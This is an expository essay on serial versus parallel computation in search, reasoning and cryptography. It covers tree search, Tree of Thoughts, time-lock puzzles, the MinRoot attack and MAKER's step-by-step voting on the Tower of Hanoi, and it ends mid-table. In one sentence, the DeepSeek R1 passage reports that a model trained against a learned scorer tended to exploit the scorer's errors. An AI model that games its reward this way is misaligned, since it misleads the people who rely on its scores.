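Virtual loss is the usual remedy. *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) describes how each worker lowers the value of every move on its way down the tree and restores it on the way back, once the real result is known. A common version counts every unfinished visit as a loss. Suppose move A has won 6 of 10 visits and move B 5 of 10, with c = 1. The first worker chooses A, which then counts as 6 wins in 11. A still scores higher than B, so the second worker chooses it too, and its record becomes 6 in 12. Now A and B have the same average,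 but B has fewer visits and so a larger bonus, and the third worker chooses B.

According to *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), most Go programs use virtual loss, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Virtual loss lets a program collect many positions and run them through the neural network together, which is much more efficient than running them one at a time.

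The workers still lose some efficiency by acting on incomplete information, since some of them explore moves that a serial search would have skipped. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) describes experiments by Richard Segal on how well parallel search scales. The search kept getting faster up to 512 threads on an emulated machine where communication took no time, but showed no significant speedup beyond 32 cores on real machines connected by a network. The limit on the real machines came mainly from the time spent exchanging results rather than from the search itself.

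### Training as a substitute for search

A program can also need less search if it is better at judging which moves are worth examining. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for training a network by having it play against itself with the help of tree search. The game was Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and tested some of the 9 × 9 networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

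Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same strength with about 15 times less search. If a network needs a tree of 512 positions, for example, one trained with ten times the compute can match it with a tree of about 34. This trade-off ends when the tree has shrunk to a single position.

This surprised Jones, who had expected a given amount of compute to help much more during play than during training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. But a developer trains the network once and has to run the search at every move. The visits in a Monte Carlo search also happen one after another, and extra processors can parallelize them only imperfectly. More training removes some of these serial steps by reducing the number of visits needed.

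Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The same odds arise in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. This toy game is best-of-n sampling with a perfect scorer. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if extra compute mostly gave a player more strategies to choose from. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength grows similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

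### Branching at the steps of a solution

A language model can search a tree in which each branch is a step of reasoning, such as a line of algebra. Unlike in a two-player board game, there is no opponent, so the search only needs to find one good path. But there are no fixed rules for listing the possible steps, and there is usually no clear result, like a win or a loss, to show how good a partial solution was.

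Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a well-known version called Tree of Thoughts in 2023. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, which is similar to the Countdown puzzles above. The player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, and each step combines two numbers into one. The model proposed possible steps and judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and a program kept the five best partial solutions at each stage. This solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles. A single chain of thought solved 4%, and at least one of 100 independent chains was correct for 49%.

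The puzzle suits branching because early mistakes are common and easy to spot. About 60% of the single chains had gone wrong by the end of the first step. With two or three small numbers left, it is often obvious that they can't make 24.

Pruning had mixed effects on mini crosswords. The search dropped a partly filled grid when GPT-4 judged one of the remaining clues impossible, which raised the share of correct words. But GPT-4 also rejected some rare words that were correct. Without pruning, the search reached the full solution of four out of 20 puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed.

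In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on competition mathematics, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a second model to score partial solutions. For training data, they completed each partial solution many times and counted how often the answer was correct, much as early Go programs evaluated positions by playing out random games. Beam search was clearly better with a small compute budget. With larger budgets its lead shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n.

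The results also depended on difficulty. On easy questions, more beam search made the answers worse because it found steps that the scoring model overrated, including repetitive lines and solutions of only one or two steps. On questions of medium difficulty, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest questions, neither method made much progress. Choosing the method and its settings by difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute.

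### When branching beats complete attempts

A simple calculation gives much the same pattern. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,070 attempts, or 30,700 steps. Now suppose a search samples eight candidates for each step and keeps one. If it always keeps a correct candidate when there is one, it succeeds 96% of the time after only 80 steps. If it does so only 90% of the time, its success rate falls to 34%. Eight complete attempts, which also take 80 steps, would include a correct one less than 1% of the time.

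If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the order reverses. A single attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and eight attempts almost always include a correct one. A search that keeps a correct candidate 99% of the time at each step succeeds only about 90% of the time, because it has to make the right choice ten times in a row. If there is a reliable check on the finished answer, complete attempts are a better use of 80 steps than search.

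Branching therefore helps when the model often goes wrong early but can usually produce a correct next step within a few tries, and when the scorer can recognise that step. The calculation assumes that the scorer's errors are random. A scorer that always gives an unusual but correct step too low a score is worse, because repeating the search repeats the mistake. Independent attempts avoid this because they are not scored until they are finished.

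DeepSeek's researchers met these problems while developing the reasoning model R1. Their January 2025 paper lists step-level scoring and Monte Carlo tree search among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether a step was correct, and a model trained against a learned scorer tended to exploit the scorer's errors. They also wrote that text allows far more continuations than a chess position does, and that they could not easily train a scorer good enough to guide the search. R1 instead learned to try approaches and backtrack within one long chain of reasoning.

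### Branching between whole answers

A search can avoid scoring partial solutions by treating each complete answer as a position in the tree. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) does this with adaptive branching. At each step, the program prompts the model either to write a new answer or to improve an existing one using feedback such as the error messages from a failed test. This combines repeated sampling, which always starts afresh, with serial revision, which always works from the latest answer.

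Earlier systems of this kind fixed the number of branches at each answer in advance. That makes sense in a board game, where each position has a limited number of legal moves, but a language model can write something different every time. Misaki and colleagues therefore give every answer in the tree an extra option, "generate another one here". The program keeps a probability distribution over each option's score. It draws one random score from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw, a rule called Thompson sampling.

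Suppose two fresh programs pass 40% and 50% of the tests, and a revision of the second passes 80%. The distribution for revising the 80% program again lies higher than the others, so the search will usually go deeper there. A fresh start still sometimes gets the highest draw, especially while the search has tried few of them and their distribution is wide. If further revisions stop helping, the distribution for that branch falls and the search widens again.

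Misaki and colleagues tested the method on programming contests and machine-learning competitions, with models that included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It consistently did better than both repeated sampling and tree search with a fixed number of branches when each used the same number of model calls. This fits the earlier finding by Gu and colleagues that revision becomes competitive once the model gets informative error messages. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 don't produce long reasoning before they answer, so the gain may be different for models that already revise their work within a chain of thought.

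The random draws also help when the search runs in parallel, because workers that consult the same tree at the same moment will often pick different options, even without a virtual loss. Revisions still have to happen in sequence, so an answer produced after five successive revisions has a serial depth of six.

Adaptive branching also shifts the scoring problem to finished answers. During a contest the full set of tests is hidden, so the search can only score programs on the few public ones, and once a program passes all of those, there is no higher score to find. For mathematics, Misaki and colleagues suggest scoring answers with a trained reward model, which would bring back the kind of errors that misdirected beam search.

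## Repeated squaring and other computations that resist parallel machines

Extra processors speed up a chess search because the tree has many branches to examine. But cryptographers have tried to design computations that take about as long on a million processors as on one. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted such a computation so that a sender could encrypt a message that nobody could read before a chosen time. Their suggested uses included sealed auction bids and a diary that stays closed for fifty years.

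### The time-lock puzzle

One simple design is to encrypt the message with a short key and leave the reader to search for the key. If a computer tests a million keys per second, a key of about 42 bits takes a month to find on average. But the tests are independent, so a thousand computers need only about 43 minutes. The search can also end much earlier or later than average, depending on where the right key comes in the search order.

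Rivest and colleagues proposed repeated squaring instead. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n along with a number t. The solver starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the number, divides by n and keeps the remainder, t times in all. The result is 2^(2^t) modulo n. The sender also publishes the sum of this result and the message's key, so a solver who has the result can subtract it to get the key and read the message.

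With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253, and the first ten squarings give:

| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 236 | 36 | 31 | 202 | 71 |

The third squaring, for example, gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. A second processor doesn't help, because it can't start the tenth squaring without the result of the ninth.

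The sender can use a shortcut because, by a theorem of Euler's, powers of 2 modulo n repeat whenever the exponent grows by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 220 here. If t is 1,000, the exponent 2^1000 has 302 digits, but its remainder after division by 220 is only 56, so the answer is 2^56 modulo 253. Since 56 = 32 + 16 + 8, the sender can multiply the remainders for 2^32, 2^16 and 2^8, which are 81, 9 and 3 in the table. The product is 2,187, and its remainder after division by 253 is 163. Finding the 56 takes nine squarings and a few doublings, and computing the power takes five more squarings, so the sender does 14 squarings instead of 1,000. For 80 trillion squarings and a modulus of 2,048 bits, the sender would need about 2,100.

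Anyone who knew 220 could do the same, but finding it is as hard as factoring n, because anyone who has it can compute the two primes. Their sum is 253 + 1 − 220 = 34, and only 11 and 23 have sum 34 and product 253. Rivest and colleagues chose primes so large that factoring n would take far longer than the squarings. A fast way to factor would make every puzzle of this kind quick to solve, and a large enough quantum computer would provide one. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports that AI companies began in October to investigate whether their latest internal models can break important cryptographic protocols.

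A shortcut that doesn't involve factoring could exist, although there is a partial argument against one. An algorithm that only adds and multiplies can at most double the highest power of the starting number at each level, so it needs t levels to reach the power 2^t. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, for algorithms limited to general arithmetic of this kind, beating repeated squaring is as hard as factoring. But a real computer can also read a number's digits, which these arguments leave out.

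Processors can also share the work within each squaring. With enough logic gates, the depth of a multiplication circuit grows only logarithmically with the number of digits. Parallel hardware can make each squaring faster, but no known method greatly reduces the number of squarings.

### The LCS35 time capsule

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule designed by the architect Frank Gehry. Rivest made a puzzle whose solution would open the capsule, and he intended it to take another 35 years to solve. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he chose the number of squarings. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 per second in 1999, and assumed this speed would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that. The result was about 80 trillion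 squarings, which would have taken almost 850 years at the 1999 speed.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he used an ordinary Intel processor of the kind in consumer PCs. A second team programmed a reconfigurable chip with a new squaring algorithm and finished on 10 May. The running times below come from Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, and the speeds follow from them:

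| Machine | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion squarings |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | almost 850 years |
| Fabrot's processor | about 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Programmable chip | about 15 million | 2 months |

Both solvers performed every squaring. The forecast failed because their hardware was much faster than Rivest's growth rates implied. Those rates predicted that a computer in 2019 would be about 22 times as fast as one in 1999, but Fabrot's processor was about 260 times as fast as the 1999 estimate, and the chip was about 5,000 times as fast. That estimate may have been low because it was for a program in Java.

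The puzzle's design therefore controlled the number of serial steps well but was a poor guide to how long they would take. Rivest has since issued a successor, which is expected to take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

### MinRoot and the parallel root

A verifiable delay function also takes a set time to compute, even on a parallel machine, but it comes with a proof that lets anyone check the result quickly. Blockchain developers want such functions for fair lotteries. In Ethereum, 32 participants can each contribute a random value in turn, and the combined values decide who proposes later blocks. The last participant sees the other values and can try several values of their own until the outcome suits them. If working out the outcome took long enough, the last participant would have to choose a value before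 knowing its effect.

Repeated squaring could provide the delay, but someone has to create n and then discard its factors. The Ethereum Foundation planned to have several parties generate n jointly, until auditors found an attack on the procedure. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues recount in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that the foundation then turned to MinRoot, which has no secret to discard. Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari had presented it as a "candidate sequential function" in *MinRoot* (2022).

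MinRoot works with remainders modulo a public 255-bit prime p. Each round takes two numbers, u and v, and replaces u with the fifth root of u + v, and v with the old u plus the round number. The fifth root of x is the number whose fifth power leaves the remainder x when divided by p. Finding it usually means raising x to a huge power, which takes about 254 squarings in a row, while checking it takes three multiplications. A typical run has 2^40 rounds, or about a trillion.

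Without the additions between the roots, the trillion roots would combine into a single power. Anyone could then reduce the exponent, as the sender of a time-lock puzzle does, because p − 1 is public.

In April 2023, the foundation invited a group of cryptographers to analyse MinRoot for three days. Their report, *Analysis of MinRoot* (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023), separates two assumptions behind the design. The first, which the group refuted, is that parallel processors can't speed up a single round. The second is that nobody can skip rounds.

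The attack works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. The attacker first prepares a table of the roots of small primes. To find the fifth root of x, many processors each multiply x by the fifth power of a different number r and check whether the remainder factors entirely into small primes. A processor that succeeds looks up the roots of those primes, multiplies them together and divides the result by r.

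Modulo 101, for example, the table lists 26 as the cube root of 2 and 53 as the cube root of 3. To find the cube root of 71, seven processors each try one value of r from 1 to 7, looking for a remainder of 71 × r³ that has no prime factors other than 2 and 3. Only r = 7 works, giving 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3. The cube root of 12 is then 26 × 26 × 53, which reduces to 74, and dividing by 7 modulo 101 gives 25. As a check, 25³ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 71.

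Biryukov and colleagues estimated the cost of several versions for MinRoot's real prime. The last column multiplies the number of processors by the number of steps and compares the result with the serial method:

| Processors | Steps in a row per root | Speedup | Processor time compared with the serial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 34 million | 68 | 3.7 | 9 million times |
| 540 million | 13 | 20 | 27 million times |
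| 25 quadrillion | 6 | 42 | 600 trillion times |

MinRoot's designers claimed that nobody with up to 2^128 processors could compute it more than twice as fast as the reference method, so all three attacks break the claim. The attacks may still be impractical, because the estimates leave out communication time between processors. At 0.9 nanoseconds per step, 13 steps take about 12 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3.5 metres. Half a billion processors would have very little time to exchange results.

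The foundation still put its plans on hold, even though a company had already developed a special chip for MinRoot. Herold and colleagues wrote that a larger prime might stop this attack, but that cryptographers have little experience of what massive parallelism can do to such functions. Two older delay functions, Sloth++ and Veedo, relied on the same assumption.

The attack shortens every round, but the trillion rounds must still run in sequence. It also doesn't work on a single time-lock puzzle, since each entry in the table would take t squarings to prepare. Another method from the workshop uses about 2,000 processors to compute the 32nd power of a 256-bit number in four steps, where repeated squaring takes five. That method doesn't require a prime modulus, so even repeated squaring can probably be done slightly faster in parallel.

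### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Time-lock puzzles are artificial, but Liu and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (ICLR 2026) that problems that resist parallel machines are also common outside cryptography. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine-learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They define inherently serial problems as those outside NC.

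Their simplest example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. The problem is to find the state of one cell after N steps.

Each step of Rule 110 is easy to parallelize, since every cell can have its own processor, but computing many steps at once appears to be hard. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if the starting row encodes a suitable program. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that this takes only polynomially more steps than an ordinary computer would need. Predicting Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, which means it is as hard to parallelize as any problem in P.

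The second example is colliding bodies. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 how to build a computer from billiard balls, with a ball on a track standing for 1 and an empty track for 0. Where two tracks cross, a single ball goes straight through, but two balls arriving together bounce off each other onto different tracks. A ball on one of those tracks therefore means that both inputs were 1, which is a logical AND. With enough crossings and walls, the balls can perform any computation, so predicting where they end up is as hard as working out the output of a circuit of logic gates. Liu and colleagues assume positions of limited precision, because the problem is even harder with unlimited precision.

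Their rule of thumb is that a problem is probably inherently serial if its natural solution is a long chain of quick steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. This has many exceptions. Graph connectivity seems to require a long walk through the graph, but pointer jumping solves it in about log n rounds. In another automaton, Rule 90, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The same rule gives a cell's state after 2^k steps if the neighbours are replaced by the starting cells 2^k places to its left and right. Since a million is the sum of seven powers of two, seven jumps replace a million steps. The two automata have rules that look equally simple, and only a proof of P-completeness gives good reason to think that the other automaton has no such shortcut.

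Their claim that even school mathematics is probably inherently serial is less convincing. They compare word problems to arithmetic circuits, where each operation uses the results of earlier ones. Evaluating such a circuit is P-complete if it can square a number repeatedly, so that the powers grow exponentially. But if the powers grow only polynomially, circuits of additions and multiplications have equivalents with a depth of about (log n)², as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Problems about prices and quantities rarely involve multiplying many numbers together. The arithmetic itself therefore doesn't show that a model needs many serial steps, though it may still need them to work out which operations a problem calls for.

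Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which longer chains of thought beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. The results from merging drafts suggest that voting is a weak way to use parallel compute, so this comparison doesn't rule out better performance from parallel chains that exchange results.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis allows for easier special cases and approximations. For example, colliding balls may in general need a step-by-step simulation, but a formula gives the position of a single planet orbiting a star. One can also estimate the pressure of a gas without tracking collisions between its molecules.

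The hypothesis also has little bearing on problems beyond P, where the main obstacle is the total work and a solution may not need long serial chains. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300. There are far too many groups, but separate processors could check them all at once, much as they could test keys in the design that Rivest and colleagues rejected.

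### An unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside NC. Liu and colleagues say their division between serial and parallel problems would not be valid if the two classes were equal.

This year's results in complexity theory have not settled whether NC equals P. In October, OpenAI proved L = BPL, so random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. In November, William Hoza proved a similar equality, NL = UL, for two kinds of guessing with very little memory. All of these classes lie inside NC, so the proofs don't separate NC from P. Fortnow writes that the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns algebraic circuits, doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes either. An OpenAI model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, but that is a different assumption, about the total time needed to solve the logic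 problem 3-SAT.

Repeated squaring, which the time-lock puzzle relies on, could have a fast parallel method even if NC and P differ. A proof that they differ would rule out such methods for P-complete problems such as Rule 110, but nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete.

The theory also misses some speedups that matter in practice, because complexity classes ignore constant factors. The attack on MinRoot makes computing each root up to 42 times faster, which is a large difference to the designer of a delay function, but a trillion rounds would still require a very long serial computation.

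### Exponentially many processors

Without NC's limit on the number of processors, a parallel machine could solve far more problems quickly, and two theorems describe how much more.

In 1978, Steven Fortune and James Wyllie studied an idealised machine whose processors share one memory and can start further processors, so their number can double at every step. They proved that the problems it can solve in polynomial time are exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, includes finding the winner from any position in Hex on boards of any size. Complexity theorists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than P.

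Part of the proof uses the pointer jumping that solves graph connectivity. A computer with s bits of memory has at most 2^s states, and each state determines the next. Each state has a worker that starts with a pointer to the next state. The number of steps each pointer spans doubles every round, so after s rounds the pointers reach the end of any computation that stops, even one that takes 2^s steps.

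The time-lock puzzle with n = 253 would need 253 workers, one for each remainder. Worker 2 starts with a pointer to 4. After one round it points to 16, after two to 9 and after three to 31, which is the result of eight squarings. At this rate, about 47 rounds would replace the 80 trillion squarings of LCS35. But with a modulus of 2,048 bits, the number of workers would have 617 digits. Testing every possible smaller factor of n at once, with one processor for each, would take fewer processors, but their number would still have 309 digits.

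Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved the second theorem in the 1980s. It shows that a parallel machine of this kind can finish any T-step computation of a Turing machine in about √T steps. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one square of a tape at a time and can then move only to a neighbouring square.

For a million steps, the method divides the computation into a thousand blocks of a thousand steps each. Within a block, the machine can visit at most a thousand squares. If each square contains 0 or 1, the machine might meet on the order of 2^1000 situations. A separate processor for each situation works out in advance what the machine would do over the next thousand steps. The processors all work at the same time, so this takes about a thousand rounds. The machine then looks up the result for each block in turn, which takes about a thousand more. The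 million steps are therefore completed in thousands of rounds, but this requires about 2^1000 processors, a number with 302 digits.

Shorter blocks need much less hardware but save less time. Blocks of 20 steps need a table with tens of millions of rows for each internal state of the machine, and they reduce the million steps to about 50,000 rounds. Blocks of 100 steps would need more than 10^30 rows. Even with one processor for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, the blocks could be no longer than about 265 steps, and the computation would still take nearly 4,000 rounds.

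Even if a rule doesn't limit the number of processors, the supply of atoms and the speed of light do. In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. The number that fit into that space grows as t³, so on a real machine the number that can contribute to an answer grows at most polynomially with the time available. Fortune and Wyllie's idealised machine is not subject to this limit because any processor can read any part of the shared memory in a single step. A developer with no legal limit on copies would run out of chips, electricity and money long before reaching the physical bound.

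## Executing a million-step puzzle with a vote at every step

One wrong squaring would have made the solution to LCS35 wrong, but computer hardware very rarely makes such errors. Language models make mistakes much more often, so they can fail at a long procedure even when every step is easy. Having several copies of a model vote on each step makes the procedure more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

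### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it gets T steps in a row right with probability p^T. At p = 0.99, that is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. A system that samples whole runs until one is perfect would need about 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps on average, and a checker to recognise the perfect one. For 2,000 steps it would need more than 500 million runs, because doubling the length squares the average number of runs needed.

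Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model with accuracy p per step can finish about ln s / ln p steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, the limit is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement that would barely show on a short test can let a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

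Real failures are less regular than this. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a "useful null model" but not a confirmed law, because long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. This affects how many whole runs a system must sample to get a perfect one. If half of all 1,000-step runs had no errors and the other half had errors at 2% of their steps, the average accuracy would still be 99%, but the system would need only about two runs.

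### The number of votes per step

Voting on each step takes far less compute than sampling whole runs if errors are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, have several copies of a model propose the next step from the same position. The system accepts a proposal once it has k more votes than any other.

In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead then has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones than its mirror image, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. Those are the odds that the vote picks the right answer, and the chance of getting all T steps right is

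1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^T.

At p = 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1. A lead of two raises them to 9,801 to 1, and a lead of three to 970,299 to 1. Each extra vote in the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long, so k grows only with the logarithm of T:

| Steps | Average number of whole runs until one is perfect | Lead needed for a 95% chance of success | Average votes per step |
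|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 1,048,575 | a number with 4,577 digits | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1 billion | a number with over 4 million digits | 6 | 6.1 |

The saving depends on voting often. If the copies voted on blocks of m steps, a copy's vote would be right only if every step in the block was right. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost for a given k would then rise by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per step, blocks of 10 steps would add about 9% to the cost, while blocks of 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000.

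### Twenty disks

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose AI lab led the Meyerson study.

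The system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. Under this strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call.

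Before the full run, the experimenters estimated several models' error rates on a random sample of moves. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, which erred on the order of once in 1,000 moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, was slightly more accurate, but gpt-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars cheaper for the full task than the other proprietary models. A 95% chance of success required a lead of three votes on each move, so the run took at least 3.1 million calls. If the error rate were exactly one in 1,000 and errors were independent, a run with a lead of three would succeed about 99.9% of the time, and a run without voting about once in 10^456 attempts.

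Errors are not fully independent, however, because a position that causes an error in one copy tends to cause errors in others. The system therefore discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and draws another. In one discarded response, the model treated moving disk 2 out from under disk 1 as legal. This left it with three legal moves where the strategy allows for one, and it went in circles until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding suspect responses clearly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole task should have had only one or two such steps.

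MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move. The first three votes settled the vast majority of steps, and after that the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round. The slowest step took 18 votes. The right move in that step was to put disk 2 on disk 13, but some copies of the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 instead.

The votes on a step can all run at once, but the next call can't start until the vote has decided the position. Meyerson and colleagues therefore calculate that running time still grows in proportion to the number of steps. The shortest responses were 256 tokens long, so a run that takes the steps in sequence has a serial depth of at least 268 million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that would take 62 days, however many copies voted. A per-chain cap of 750 tokens would allow the whole run, while an end-to-end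 cap of a million tokens would stop it before the 4,000th move.

### Adding up a list of numbers

Sinha and colleagues tested long execution on an even simpler task. The prompt lists a hundred five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model adds that word's value to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or recall facts from training.

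Without a chain of thought, most of the seven open models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why accuracy fell, the experimenters rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. A long history of correct answers barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they too did worse when the history contained wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict a likely continuation of a text. If the text already contains many mistakes, another is likely to follow.

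Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely ones. They also started each turn without their earlier thinking and did not refer back to their earlier answers. Models without thinking improved when their context included only the most recent turns. MAKER goes further, giving each call only the position and the previous move.

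AI agents can follow a similar pattern. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents usually made their first error early in a run, and their accuracy per step did not recover afterwards. The paper recommends checking individual steps wherever this is easy, since a test of the final result comes too late to save the run.

In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues also tested whether voting could replace a chain of thought. They gave the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 two words per turn. In one condition, the model wrote out its reasoning. In the other, it answered directly many times, using the same number of tokens on average, and they took the most common answer. Voting did slightly better than a single direct answer, but far worse than the chain of thought and worse than a larger model answering directly.

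MAKER's votes came from short chains of thought, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the Hanoi result. Although gpt-4.1-mini is not a reasoning model, it wrote at least a couple of hundred tokens for each move, listing the top disks and checking which moves were legal. In the running-sum test, the models answered directly, and none could reliably add two values in one turn without writing out the working. A vote helps only when the right answer is already the most common one, and a model may need some serial reasoning to reach that point.

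The running-sum task doesn't require a long chain, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory add the whole list in parallel. Their results therefore show what models had learned to do by 2025. With thinking enabled, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

### A few hard steps

Even with written reasoning, a model may get most steps right and a few consistently wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports this pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 168 for n = 12. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy, each call proposed one move, and a move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted.

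OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors at any step of the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Often it chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical pieces when writing out the new position. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage. With step-by-step voting, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping 76% of the time for n = 11 and 16% for n = 12.

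Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model look further ahead when the votes disagree, by writing out eight moves in a row from either the current position or the one before. The system discards sequences that contradict moves it has already accepted and counts the others as votes on the current move. This raised o4-mini's success rate for n = 12 from 16% to 56%, but it also raised token use from 1.3 million to 5.6 million per puzzle.

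A longer sequence helps because a step can be easier when the model starts from an earlier position. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 with n = 15, the model was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. More votes from the same starting point would not have had this effect. Different steps were hard for different models, so a vote among several models might also help.

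### Computing any move directly

MAKER makes its calls in order because its strategy gives only the next move. But there is also a formula that gives any move in the Tower of Hanoi from its number alone. Number the moves from 1, the disks from 1 for the smallest, and the pegs 0, 1 and 2. Write the move number k in binary, and let d be the value of its rightmost 1, which is the largest power of two that divides k. If d is 1, the move involves disk 1. If d is 2 it involves disk 2, if d is 4 disk 3, and so on. For an odd number of disks, the disk moves

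from peg (k − d) mod 3 to peg (k + d) mod 3,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. With three disks, this gives the full solution:

| k | Binary | d | Disk | k − d | From peg | k + d | To peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
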